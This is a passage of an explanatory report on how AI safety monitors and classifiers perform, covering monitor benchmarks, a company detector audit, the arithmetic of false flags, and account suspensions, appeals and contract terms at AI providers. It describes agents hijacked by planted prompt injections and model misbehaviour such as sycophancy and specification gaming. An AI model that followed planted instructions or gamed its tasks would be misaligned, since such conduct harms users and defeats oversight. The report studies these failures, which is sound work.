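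This is because every transcript in this test contains a planted malicious instruction, including the legitimate ones, where the agent ignores it and finishes the user's job. A monitor that scores the conversation receives that instruction whether or not the agent follows it. The monitor gave the top score to 63% of the legitimate runs, so any threshold low enough to flag anything would flag at least 63% of them.

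These would be particularly bad wrongful stops, because the user asked for something harmless and the agent acted correctly. They would also make attacks easier, because an attacker who couldn't hijack a company's agent could still halt it by emailing it malicious instructions.

Ready-made safety classifiers also had trouble with planted instructions. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.80 on them, compared with 0.91 on split-up requests. It sorts text into categories of harmful content, and none of them covers an agent following instructions planted by an outsider.

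### Early flags

Monitors that judge actions flagged most of the harmful runs with split-up requests, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 33–50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags were early, and at most 3% of harmful runs were flagged late.

A flag raised before the point the benchmark labels as harmful may still be right. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or searching for a target's passwords. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the benchmark's label was probably a few messages late. Only one was clearly wrong. If the aim is to prevent harm, it is better to stop a phishing campaign at the draft than after the emails start going out, though the benchmark gives no credit for stopping it early.

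Early flags make a stop harder to review. If a monitor ends the run at message 14, the transcript contains a deceptive email that nobody has sent. A security firm hired to test a client's staff with fake phishing emails would leave the same transcript, so a reviewer who read only the transcript could not tell whether the stop was wrongful.

Whether an intervention counts as early also depends on how the benchmark defines the window. Pramod and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier benchmark marked both the start and the end of the window. But *PASTABench* (September 2026) also sorts interventions into early, on time and late. Its window opens at the first clear sign of risk and closes one round before the irreversible harm, so it might count a flag on the phishing draft as on time.

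A monitor can also catch most bad runs but catch them too late to stop them. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 fixed text patterns on coding agents. The patterns caught 86% of the runs in which an agent went wrong, but only 23% of those catches came within a set number of steps after the agent went wrong, which was statistically no better than raising the alerts at random moments.

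The Oxford team also copied harmful runs up to the first harmful step and then had the agent refuse. On most models, monitors that judge actions flagged 28–48% of these copies because of something the agent did before refusing. The monitor that judges the whole conversation flagged over 80% on nearly every model, and it usually gave the refusal itself a high score. When an agent refuses because a request looks like fraud, the refusal gives the monitor evidence that the request is fraudulent. The users in these transcripts did want something harmful, so they have a weak claim to a wrongful stop, but the stop would prevent nothing because the agent had already refused.

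### What a 10% limit means

If a monitor used its full 10% allowance for false flags and stopped every run it flagged, it would stop one legitimate run in ten, and no provider could sell such a service. The researchers treat the limit as a budget for human review, where a false flag takes up a reviewer's time and the customer may never notice.

The results don't show how well these monitors would work at false-positive rates a provider could accept. At a limit of 2%, which some earlier research uses, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack on Gemma had no usable threshold. Too many legitimate runs had the same top scores as harmful ones, and no threshold can separate runs with the same score.

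Setting the threshold in advance is also hard. The researchers picked the thresholds behind the table's percentages after seeing the results. When they instead set the threshold on a separate sample of 58 legitimate runs, the action-judging monitor on Gemma flagged 13% of the remaining legitimate runs with split-up requests, up from 10%. The share of harmful runs first flagged in the window fell from 43% to 21%. A provider can tune on far more traffic, but its customers' work changes from month to month.

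These results all come from artificial transcripts. Gemma wrote most of the agents' messages and simulated the tools' results, and another model marked where the harm begins in split-up requests. When a second model re-marked 40 of the transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 27. The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison between judging actions and judging conversations, which is probably sound because it held on every model that ran both monitors.

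### AutoMonitor-Bench

The Oxford benchmark mostly covers people misusing an agent. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise misbehaviour by another model. It contains 1,505 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same task, but only one contains misbehaviour.

The misbehaviour takes three forms. In safety and permission violations, the model helps with a harmful request or writes insecure code. In sycophancy, it abandons a correct answer, for example because the user claims to be certain of a wrong one. In specification gaming, it exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. The researchers report a miss rate, which is the share of misbehaving answers that a monitor fails to flag, and a false alarm rate, which is another name for the false positive rate.

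They tested 22 models, most of them fairly cheap, since a monitor has to read so much text. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. The researchers give exact figures for four models, first when the monitor only had to answer yes or no, and then when it also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported:

| Monitor | Missed, yes or no | False alarms, yes or no | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
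|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Three of the four monitors raised more false alarms when they had to quote evidence, even though they were instructed not to speculate and to report nothing if the evidence was weak. This is probably because a monitor searching for a suspicious quote can nearly always find one. When DeepSeek-V3 had to quote evidence, it missed almost none of the safety and permission violations, but flagged 69% of the harmless answers paired with them. Customers could respond more easily if a provider sent them the passage behind a flag, but the passage alone wouldn't make the flag much more credible.

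Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was a moderate −0.54, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 would be no relationship. Some models did better than others on both measures, so a provider can reduce both kinds of error by using a better model.

Training monitors was less promising. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. When trained on sycophancy instead, the model missed little misbehaviour of any kind but raised false alarms on 64–93% of harmless answers. A low error rate on misbehaviour a provider already knows about may therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate on new kinds.

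False alarm rates of 30–60% are hundreds of times higher than a provider could tolerate, but they almost certainly overstate the rates on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose or altered the tasks to provoke misbehaviour. Some of the alarms counted as false may also be correct. For questions about harmful topics, the answer labelled "harmless" is the one that human raters preferred out of two, and both may be harmful.

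### Snowflake's audit

Snowflake built a detector for people who use agents for cyber misuse, and tested it on a stored set of its own internal data. The detector reconstructs what an agent did from its messages, tool calls and results, and flags whole sessions. Reviewers then examined 610 flagged sessions, looking at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome:

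| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if every candidate and unresolved case was real. The higher figure matches the invented base-rate example near the beginning, where 8% of flags were correct.

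The audit doesn't give the false positive rate, because Snowflake doesn't say how many legitimate sessions the detector passed without a flag. Precision would be the same whatever that number was, but the false positive rate would be 5.6% if the 561 false positives came from 10,000 legitimate sessions, and a respectable 0.056% if they came from a million.

Snowflake is reporting on its own detector and has a product to sell, but a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to lead with a figure like 3.4%. Snowflake did the review before letting the detector block anything, and says the results do not measure accuracy in production. Its reviewers also used a conservative standard, which may have kept some real cases out of the confirmed group.

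Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models in a list of plans for the next phase. High accuracy means very little when harm is rare, because if one session in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Most of the false flags were on work that involves the same steps as an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence in a flag poorly predicted whether the flag was correct. The reviewers had to find out who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to ask for it.

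Snowflake could do this because it was investigating people who worked for it. An API provider reviewing the same 610 transcripts from a customer would usually lack this evidence, and would probably clear far fewer than 561 unless it asked the customer.

### How small error rates add up

A long agent run can involve hundreds of checks, and a single false flag may be enough to stop it. If each check on a legitimate run has a false positive rate of p, and the checks are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is

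1 − (1 − p)^n.

A monitor that is wrong once in 10,000 checks (p = 0.01%) would stop about 4.9% of legitimate runs when n = 500.

| False positive rate per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 87% |

If each run is checked 500 times, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.002%, or one false flag in 50,000 checks, to stop no more than 1% of legitimate runs.

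The formula applies to rates per check. The 10% limit in the Oxford benchmark is a rate per run, so it already includes the errors that accumulate over repeated checks. But an error rate measured on short transcripts can be far too low for long jobs, and the legitimate runs in the benchmark's main test of split-up requests average only about 28 messages. If each message carried the same independent risk, a monitor that flagged 10% of those runs would flag about 85% of legitimate runs with 500 messages.

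The checks usually aren't independent. A monitor that accepts one deletion will probably accept the next, and one that re-reads the whole history at every step judges mostly the same text each time. The share of runs stopped can't exceed n × p, whether or not the checks are independent. With 500 checks at 0.01%, that limit is 5%, so the 4.9% is close to the worst case and the true figure could be much lower.

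But when the true figure is lower, the errors usually fall on fewer customers. Suppose 1% of legitimate runs are security work, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the checks on those runs and none on the rest. The average false positive rate per check is still 0.01%. With 500 checks per run, the monitor would stop only about 1% of all legitimate runs, but more than 99% of the security runs. Snowflake's audit suggests that false flags cluster this way in practice.

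Claude Code's classifier for risky actions may be another example. The 0.4% false positive rate quoted earlier comes from 10,000 real tool calls, according to the technology blog gu-log (2026), so it represents about 40 mistakes. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 examples. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the agent did server maintenance, with instructions that varied in specificity and in how much damage a mistake could do. The classifier blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions, or 19.8%, and missed 81% of those it should have blocked. This is a second-hand account of 253 actions, and another model did most of the labelling. But a fifty-fold difference in the false positive rate is too large to ignore, and a company that uses agents mainly for server maintenance shouldn't expect a rate of 0.4%.

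Accumulated false flags do much less damage if a single one doesn't end the run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-flag rate of 0.4%, a legitimate run with 500 checks would have two false blocks on average, and 87% of such runs would fail if a single flag ended the run. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 0.003%. The real chance is probably much higher, since an agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar, but it is still far below 87%.

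### When a stop is worth it

A provider that has a flag in front of it needs to know whether stopping the work would do more good than harm. Let π be the probability that the flag is right, L the loss if the harmful work runs to completion, a the share of that loss that a stop could still avoid, and C the cost of a wrongful stop. Stopping saves aL if the flag is right and costs C if it is wrong, so the provider should stop if

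πaL > (1 − π)C.

In this example, a flag has an 8% chance of being right, the top of the range in Snowflake's audit. Half the possible loss is still avoidable, and a wrongful stop costs the customer $2,000. The expected cost of stopping the work is therefore 0.92 × $2,000 = $1,840. If the possible loss is $1,000,000, stopping prevents an expected loss of 0.08 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $40,000, so the provider should stop the work. If the possible loss is $10,000, stopping prevents an expected loss of $400, so the provider should let the work continue. The expected cost and benefit of stopping are equal when the possible loss is $46,000.

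The rule is equivalent to π > C / (C + aL), which gives the lowest probability at which a stop is worthwhile. This threshold is 0.4% for the $1,000,000 loss and about 29% for the $10,000 loss. Snowflake's detector falls far below 29%.

The harm window is useful because the share a depends on timing. At message 25 of the password theft, a is close to 1. By message 60, the attacker has the passwords but not the financial data, so perhaps half the harm is still avoidable. After message 68, a is close to zero, though the provider may still have good reason to act against the account. For a planted instruction, the window is so short that a will often be near zero before an asynchronous monitor reacts.

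The weakest input is usually L. If someone thinks that help with a biological weapon could contribute to a loss of $1 billion, and keeps the other figures the same, a stop is worthwhile even if the flag has only a 0.0004% chance of being right. Almost any flag would pass that test. This is roughly the argument for blocking biology questions that are very likely harmless. L should include only the loss that the model's answer would add to what the attacker could cause anyway, so the argument depends mainly on how large that extra loss is. A researcher who thinks the answer is already in a textbook would put L near zero, and better data on false positives wouldn't settle a disagreement about L.

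π should also be the probability for this particular flag. A provider that knows a customer is a security firm with a signed contract for the work should use a much lower figure than the average for its monitor. And C has to include everything that a stop can break, such as the 1,000 customer records left in a temporary file in the earlier migration.

A pause makes C much smaller. If the customer can look at the flag and resume within minutes, a wrongful pause might cost $50. For the $10,000 loss, the comparison is then $400 against $46, so the provider should pause the work but not stop it.

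The review during the pause then changes π. Suppose again that the reviewer confirms 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. If the reviewer confirms the flag, π rises from 8% to about 61%, and stopping becomes worthwhile for the $10,000 loss. If the reviewer clears it, π falls to about 0.9%, and the work should resume. For the $1,000,000 loss, however, 0.9% is still above the 0.4% threshold for stopping, so the rule would keep the work stopped even after the reviewer cleared the flag. The reviewer would have to confirm about 96% of correct flags before clearing one justified resuming the work.

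## Account suspensions and appeals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Providers also count the flags on an account. Even if each flag only delays or blocks an answer, enough of them can lead to action against the whole account. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers appeal, and Anthropic publishes how many appeals succeed.

### How flags add up

OpenAI's Astra system card says that accounts reaching set thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber risk may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one. OpenAI doesn't say which cases, so it could in principle ban an account before anyone has read the flagged work.

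At this stage OpenAI looks for patterns, and it may act against dual-use work that shows signs of malicious intent or a steady escalation towards harm. Its examples for cybersecurity are repeated attempts at exploit chaining (combining several flaws into one attack) and large-scale searches for vulnerabilities. Some security researchers do both for a living, so their ordinary work could look like escalation. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

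Suspension is the last of several possible measures. If an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI can also temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI can count requests from ChatGPT and Codex together, so a day of security work in Codex may slow down unrelated questions in ChatGPT. New suspicious activity extends the extra checks.

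OpenAI describes two procedures for API customers that use a seven-day period differently. In its guide to safety checks, written for GPT-5, OpenAI says that an organisation that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Under the cybersecurity checks described earlier, the organisation instead loses access for seven days. A developer who has read only the GPT-5 guide could think they have a week to fix the problem when OpenAI has already cut off their access.

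OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, or say whether they depend on the number of flags or on their share of the customer's traffic. These two rules would affect small and large developers differently. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of requests. A small developer that sends 10,000 requests a week can expect one false flag, and a large one that sends 1,000,000 can expect 100. If ten flags a week trigger a review, the large developer will always be under review, even without any misuse. If the trigger is instead 0.1% of traffic, false flags alone will rarely affect either developer. But a single end user who causes 20 flags in a week will push the small developer over its limit of 10, while the large developer will stay far below its limit of 1,000.

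Some suspensions begin with something other than a misuse flag. OpenAI also deactivates accounts for improperly shared API keys and failed identity checks, and may temporarily suspend an account it thinks someone has broken into. Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported locations. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints from people who said Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. If the complaints are accurate, Anthropic was probably enforcing its regional rules.

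### Notice and appeal

OpenAI sends warnings for some violations before it deactivates an account. Its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance for customers to change how they use the service, and says they can appeal it. Anthropic also warns customers, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on thresholds across the entire API account.

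OpenAI's deactivation notices can be very short. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes a July email in which OpenAI said it had detected activity its policies don't permit and had immediately terminated the organisation's access. When the customer tried to log in, the error `account_deactivated` appeared. Other customers report that OpenAI named a category, such as "Cyber Abuse" or child safety, but none mentions being told which request was the problem.

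OpenAI customers can appeal through a link in the email or, if they can't find it, through a public form. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, an account of how the customer uses the service and any steps taken to fix the problem. If the customer suspects that someone has broken into the account, it also asks for the dates and details of any unauthorised charges. OpenAI says it will review the request "as promptly as possible", but it gives no deadline and doesn't promise to explain the result.

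To appeal a ban, an Anthropic customer logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can click "Request a review". Banned customers on individual plans can usually export their data themselves, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. This is useful because an appeal can take a long time. Anthropic says on its help page that responses are currently slower than normal.

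Both companies ask customers to contest an accusation they may know very little about. A developer whose product sends 400,000 requests a month can describe the product and deny any cyberattacks, but can't explain the one request that looked like an attack without knowing which one it was. An honest developer with good logs could look up the request if given its ID. The ID would help a real attacker much less than a full explanation of the classifier's decision would.

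### The wrongful suspensions of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended some user accounts by mistake. On its status page, it attributed the suspensions to "an issue" but did not give the technical cause or the number of accounts affected.

Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the full sequence of updates, and Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) gives the early ones in UTC:

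| Time (UTC) | OpenAI's update |
|---|---|
| 5 June, 13:26 | It is investigating |
| 15:19 | It has wrongly suspended some accounts and is restoring them |
| 16:09 | All affected services have recovered |
| 19:09 | It has restored access and is still repairing subscriptions and credits |
| 21:19 | It is finding more affected users |
| 6 June, 06:16 | It has restored access, emailed the affected users and closed the incident |

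The incident lasted nearly 17 hours from the first update to the last. Pulsetic lists it as a "minor" incident of 2 hours and 42 minutes because it stopped counting when OpenAI first marked the problem as resolved. Comparing providers by such figures would understate the length of this incident by a factor of six, at least for the customers whom OpenAI found last.

OpenAI didn't mention compensation for lost work in its updates. The affected components included login and the Codex API, but OpenAI referred only to "user accounts", so it's unclear whether any developers lost API access for their own products.

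It's also unclear whether a monitor caused the suspensions. A classifier could have wrongly flagged the accounts, or a software fault could have suspended accounts that nobody had flagged. In either case, OpenAI recognised a common error and repaired the accounts together, which is much better for customers than having to prove their innocence one at a time. An appeal might not uncover this kind of error. If a fault has added a false violation to an account's record, a reviewer who looks only at that record may take the violation as real.

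This may have happened to at least one person. A customer in another forum thread, also called *Account Deactivated*, reported that OpenAI had rejected their appeal, called the decision final and declined to give details. The customer seems to have lost access on 5 June, but OpenAI could have suspended the account that day for an unrelated reason.

### What customers say about the process

The developer forum contains many such complaints. They are unverified and one-sided, and the people who post them are self-selected. Someone who had used the service for fraud would be unlikely to admit it, and someone who won an appeal quickly would have little reason to post. The reports therefore show what customers say about the process, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

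Several reported suspensions involve ordinary technical work. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, from December 2025, a customer said OpenAI deactivated their organisation after they used Codex to write commands for moving their own server. The notice contained no appeal link. OpenAI directs people without a link to its form or its help chat, but the customer said the deactivation also locked them out of the chat. They were still waiting ten days later.

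*Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* describes a developer who received a warning about a day after using Codex to build a tool for exporting account records from their company's own platform. The developer appealed, and OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt or the rule. The developer kept their account but did not know what to avoid next time, and exports are a routine part of business software. OpenAI's staff called clearer information a useful suggestion and said they would pass it on, but gave no timeline.

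*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* describes a recruiter who had been pasting in the CVs of candidates for security jobs. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. The recruiter thought these phrases had caused the deactivation, but this was a guess, because OpenAI hadn't told them which conversation it had flagged. If the guess is right, the monitor reacted to text that the user had only asked the model to read, much as some monitors in the Oxford benchmark reacted to planted instructions that the agent ignored.

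The speed of some rejections is harder to explain. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, the owner of a small scriptwriting bot reported losing both an API account and a personal ChatGPT account, and having an appeal rejected within seconds. A Russian-language news report, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), describes similar complaints in November. One user said OpenAI had rejected two appeals, one in a few minutes and the other in about a minute. A Ukrainian report, Мінфін's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026), says OpenAI's support staff answered one complaint by saying that such cases need individual consideration. There is no confirmation that the November cases were connected.

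If the bot owner's timing is accurate, software rejected that appeal, because nobody can read an explanation and check it against the logs in a few seconds. OpenAI had said "our team will review your request". Automatic rejection may make sense for someone who runs thousands of spam accounts and appeals every ban. But if the software uses only the data the original monitor used, it doesn't consider the customer's explanation and will tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

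In several of these threads, an OpenAI employee took up the case after the customer posted. OpenAI had rejected the recruiter's appeal and said it would consider no more, but staff then contacted the recruiter through a support ticket. In *Account Deactivated*, an employee advised a customer to appeal again, and the customer replied that the system wouldn't allow it. The forum therefore seems to work as an informal second appeal, which may help customers who use it but is unfair to those who don't know about it or can't discuss their work in public.

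### A company restored after 15 hours

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial technology company. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that employees lost their conversation histories and their integrations between Claude and other software. The reports describe disruption to Belo's internal work and don't mention problems for customers of its payments app.

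NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice Anthropic sent. Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations and that its team had reviewed these signals to validate the findings. It did not name any policy. Belo's chief technology officer complained on X that his company could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his post. In an email to him, it said it had investigated the appeal and apologised for the inconvenience.

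It was Belo that called the case a "false positive", but Anthropic's reversal and apology make it much better evidence than a forum complaint. The case also shows that human review before a suspension isn't always enough. The reviewers may have checked only that the signals were real, and not whether Belo had a legitimate explanation, which they could hardly have known without asking the company.

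The officer implied that posting on X had helped. That may be true, but Anthropic might have reached the same result through the form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) mentions many users who claimed they had been filling in that form for months without success. A well-known company can attract more attention than most of those users.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

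Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. The rate was much lower in two earlier periods, according to Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic's later figures:

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
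| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The jump could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting them. Much of it could come from a single round of mistaken bans that Anthropic later reversed. The number of bans also rose about sixteenfold in a year, from 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

The false positive rate differs from the appeal success rate because it also depends on the total number of legitimate accounts. Anthropic doesn't give that total with its ban figures. If it wrongly banned exactly 42,000 accounts, the false positive rate would be 0.21% with 20 million legitimate accounts and 0.04% with 100 million.

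The 10.6% reversal rate covers only bans that were appealed, which were at most about 3.5% of all bans (fewer if some accounts appealed more than once), so it doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. If every banned user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and the reviewers made no mistakes, the 42,000 reversals would mean that 0.4% of bans were wrong. If the bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, about 1.2 million bans would be wrong. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, and someone who loses 500 spam accounts may just create more. But legitimate users may also give up, miss the email or switch to another provider.

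The reviewers can err too. Let w be the share of appeals that come from wrongly banned users, s the share of those that the reviewers grant, and f the share of unjustified appeals that they grant by mistake. The success rate is then

ws + (1 − w)f.

If reviewers grant 90% of justified appeals and 5% of unjustified ones, a success rate of 10.6% means that about 7% of appeals were justified. If they grant only 30% of justified appeals and 1% of unjustified ones, the same success rate means that about 33% were justified. In the second case, Anthropic would have received about 131,000 justified appeals and rejected about 92,000 of them.

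The figure also has smaller problems. A person who files the form three times may count as three appeals. Some appeals received in June were presumably still undecided at the end of the month, and some of the reversals may concern bans from 2025. The totals also combine bans for misuse with bans for violating regional and other terms, and don't separate API customers from people who chat with Claude. A developer can't use them to estimate its own risk, but they show that Anthropic has reversed thousands of wrongful bans.

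OpenAI doesn't appear to publish comparable worldwide figures. For the same six months, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of child exploitation. The page also links to OpenAI's transparency reports under European Union law. OpenAI says its 2024 report covers terminations of ChatGPT accounts for content-related violations. According to its 2025 report, the legal reporting requirement extends to complaints and the use of automated tools. Such reports could provide some information about appeals in Europe, but they can't replace global totals that include the API.

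### One end user or one stolen key

An account suspension does particular harm to a developer because many people can depend on one account. If an accounting firm's 20,000 clients use an assistant built on the API, one client's misuse can cut off the other 19,999. Suppose that each year one end user in 10,000 misuses a product badly enough for the provider to act against the whole account. Even if the developer does nothing wrong itself, its chance of losing access that year is about 5% with 500 end users and about 86% with 20,000.

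Developers sometimes can't fix the problem in the time allowed. In an older forum thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, the owner of an app with thousands of public users received a policy warning and worried that finding the responsible users and updating the app might take more than 14 days. The owner also feared losing the custom models they had trained through the API.

The same problem arises inside a company. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a Hacker News discussion from April 2026, a customer complained that Anthropic had banned their whole organisation, and pointed out that one careless or angry employee could cause this at any business. The report is unverified, like those on OpenAI's forum. The customer also had a separate API account with the same administrators. Its keys still worked, so their product stayed online, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill. But the ban covered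 the administrators' email addresses, so they couldn't see usage or billing and would have struggled to notice a sudden rise in spending or misuse.

OpenAI's safety identifiers address part of this. A developer can make them by hashing its end users' email addresses or usernames, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the originals. Suppose the accounting firm's 20,000 clients each send 50 requests in a week, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of those requests. One client also tries to plan a cyberattack and causes 30 correct flags. Without identifiers, OpenAI receives 130 flags from one organisation. With them, it can see roughly 100 people with one flag each and one person with 30, and can block only that person. OpenAI also lets developers route warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier to their own support staff.

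This works less well when false flags cluster. If one client is a security consultancy, it might collect 30 false flags in a week and look just like the attacker. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier. The developer can't properly solve this by issuing a new one, because OpenAI expects developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. The consultancy's contract is with the accounting firm, so it may not know which company blocked it.

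How well the identifiers work also depends on the developer's own controls. OpenAI suggests using a session ID for visitors who aren't logged in, but a blocked visitor can presumably get a new one by starting another session. A developer that uses several of OpenAI's interfaces has to send the same identifier to each, because identifiers don't carry over between them. Even then, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations by its end users.

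In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company said it used the API only for three small demonstrations on its website. It received a warning on 6 April and asked questions that OpenAI didn't answer. OpenAI later deactivated the account and rejected the company's appeal with a standard reply. The company strongly suspected that someone had stolen a key or broken into the account. An OpenAI employee offered to look at the case, but the thread doesn't record the outcome.

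If the company is right, the monitor may still have flagged the requests correctly, because a thief could have used the key to request the material that OpenAI said it had found. A reviewer who reread those requests would confirm the flag and reject the appeal, even though the suspension was wrongful. The reviewer would have to find out who sent the requests, and their content may not show that. Their times and network addresses would be more useful, because the company could compare them with its own server logs. But OpenAI asks the customer for the dates of a suspected break-in, and a company that hasn't been told when the flagged requests were sent may have to guess. It could look for unusual charges, though a thief who sent only a few requests would barely change the bill.

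Safety identifiers don't prevent this, because a thief with the key can leave them out or invent a new one for every request. They could still help the company afterwards. If its software attaches a valid identifier to every request, the lack of one on the flagged requests is good evidence that someone else sent them. The company could use that evidence only if OpenAI told it which requests were flagged.

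## Who bears the cost of a stopped task under service contracts

A customer that wins its appeal gets its account back, but that doesn't compensate it for the work it lost in the meantime. Its contract mainly determines whether it can recover that loss, and providers' standard contracts leave nearly all of it with the customer.

### Three standard contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, apply to its API. The OpenAI clauses in the table come from the services agreement that applied from 31 May 2025. The current agreement replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. Extracts published by ConductAtlas show the same wording on refunds and indirect losses, but other clauses may have changed.

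Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from Anthropic and other companies to its cloud customers. AWS (2026) last updated its general customer agreement on 1 June. If that agreement conflicts with the terms for a particular service, the service terms take priority.

| | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Legal requirement; violation of the agreement or policies; need to prevent or end a "Security Emergency" (8.2) | Reasonable belief in a risk to the service, a violation, a legal bar or a material rise in costs; suspension by a vendor (I.3.a) | Reasonable determination of a security risk, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach or non-payment (4.1) |
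| Notice | Reasonable efforts to notify beforehand, unless it is reasonably necessary to act first (8.2) | Reasonable efforts to give written notice (I.3.b) | Suspension can begin immediately upon notice (4.1) |
| Restoring access | Reasonable efforts to cooperate once the customer has resolved the problem (8.2) | Reasonable efforts to resume once the cause is cured, if it can be (I.3.b) | No duty in the suspension clause |
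| Refunds and credits | Fees non-refundable, with exceptions for law and the agreement itself (6.1) | Prepaid credits non-refundable (separate credit terms) | Customer owes the fees AWS bills for the suspension (4.2) |
| Uptime | No promise in the agreement; the service must match its documentation (12.1) | No promise of uninterrupted use (L.2) | Only under a separate agreement for certain services (1.1); no credits during a suspension (4.2) |
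| Limit on liability | Payments in the previous 12 months; no lost profits (14) | Fees for the previous 12 months; no lost profits or data (L.3); nothing for a suspension (I.3.b) | Payments for the affected service in the previous 12 months (9.2); no lost revenue, and only service credits for unavailability (9.1) |

A wrongful stop isn't necessarily a breach of contract. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes, even mistakenly, that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. Its terms could have permitted the April suspension of Belo's accounts, which it later reversed and apologised for. OpenAI's wording looks stricter because it requires an actual violation of the agreement or a policy by the customer, but OpenAI may also suspend a customer to prevent a "Security Emergency". That includes any use that could reasonably result in a security risk or a credible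 risk of harm, so an authorised test of a client's defences could qualify without breaking any rule.

The clauses that require providers to restore access are written for customers who have something to fix, which a wrongly suspended customer may not. An arbitrator might read the clauses as also covering the provider's own mistakes, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a deadline for finding those mistakes.

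None of the suspension clauses requires the company to give reasons. Before Anthropic can end a contract for breach, it has to describe the breach and give the customer 30 days to cure it, but to suspend the customer it only has to make reasonable efforts to send written notice.

Money already paid is hard to get back. Under OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* and Anthropic's *Credit Terms*, purchased credits are non-refundable and expire after a year. However, an OpenAI help page that seems to concern ChatGPT credits lists a confirmed "incorrect account restriction" as a possible ground for refunding unused credits. AWS may choose not to bill a suspended customer for the period after suspension unless it reinstates the account (3.1). A customer that AWS wrongly suspended and then restored may therefore have to pay for that period, even though one whose account is never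 restored may not.

Companies usually put an uptime promise in a separate service-level agreement, which gives customers credits if the service is unavailable for too long. Such an agreement would be little help when a single conversation is stopped. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a service that is still answering other customers' requests probably counts as available.

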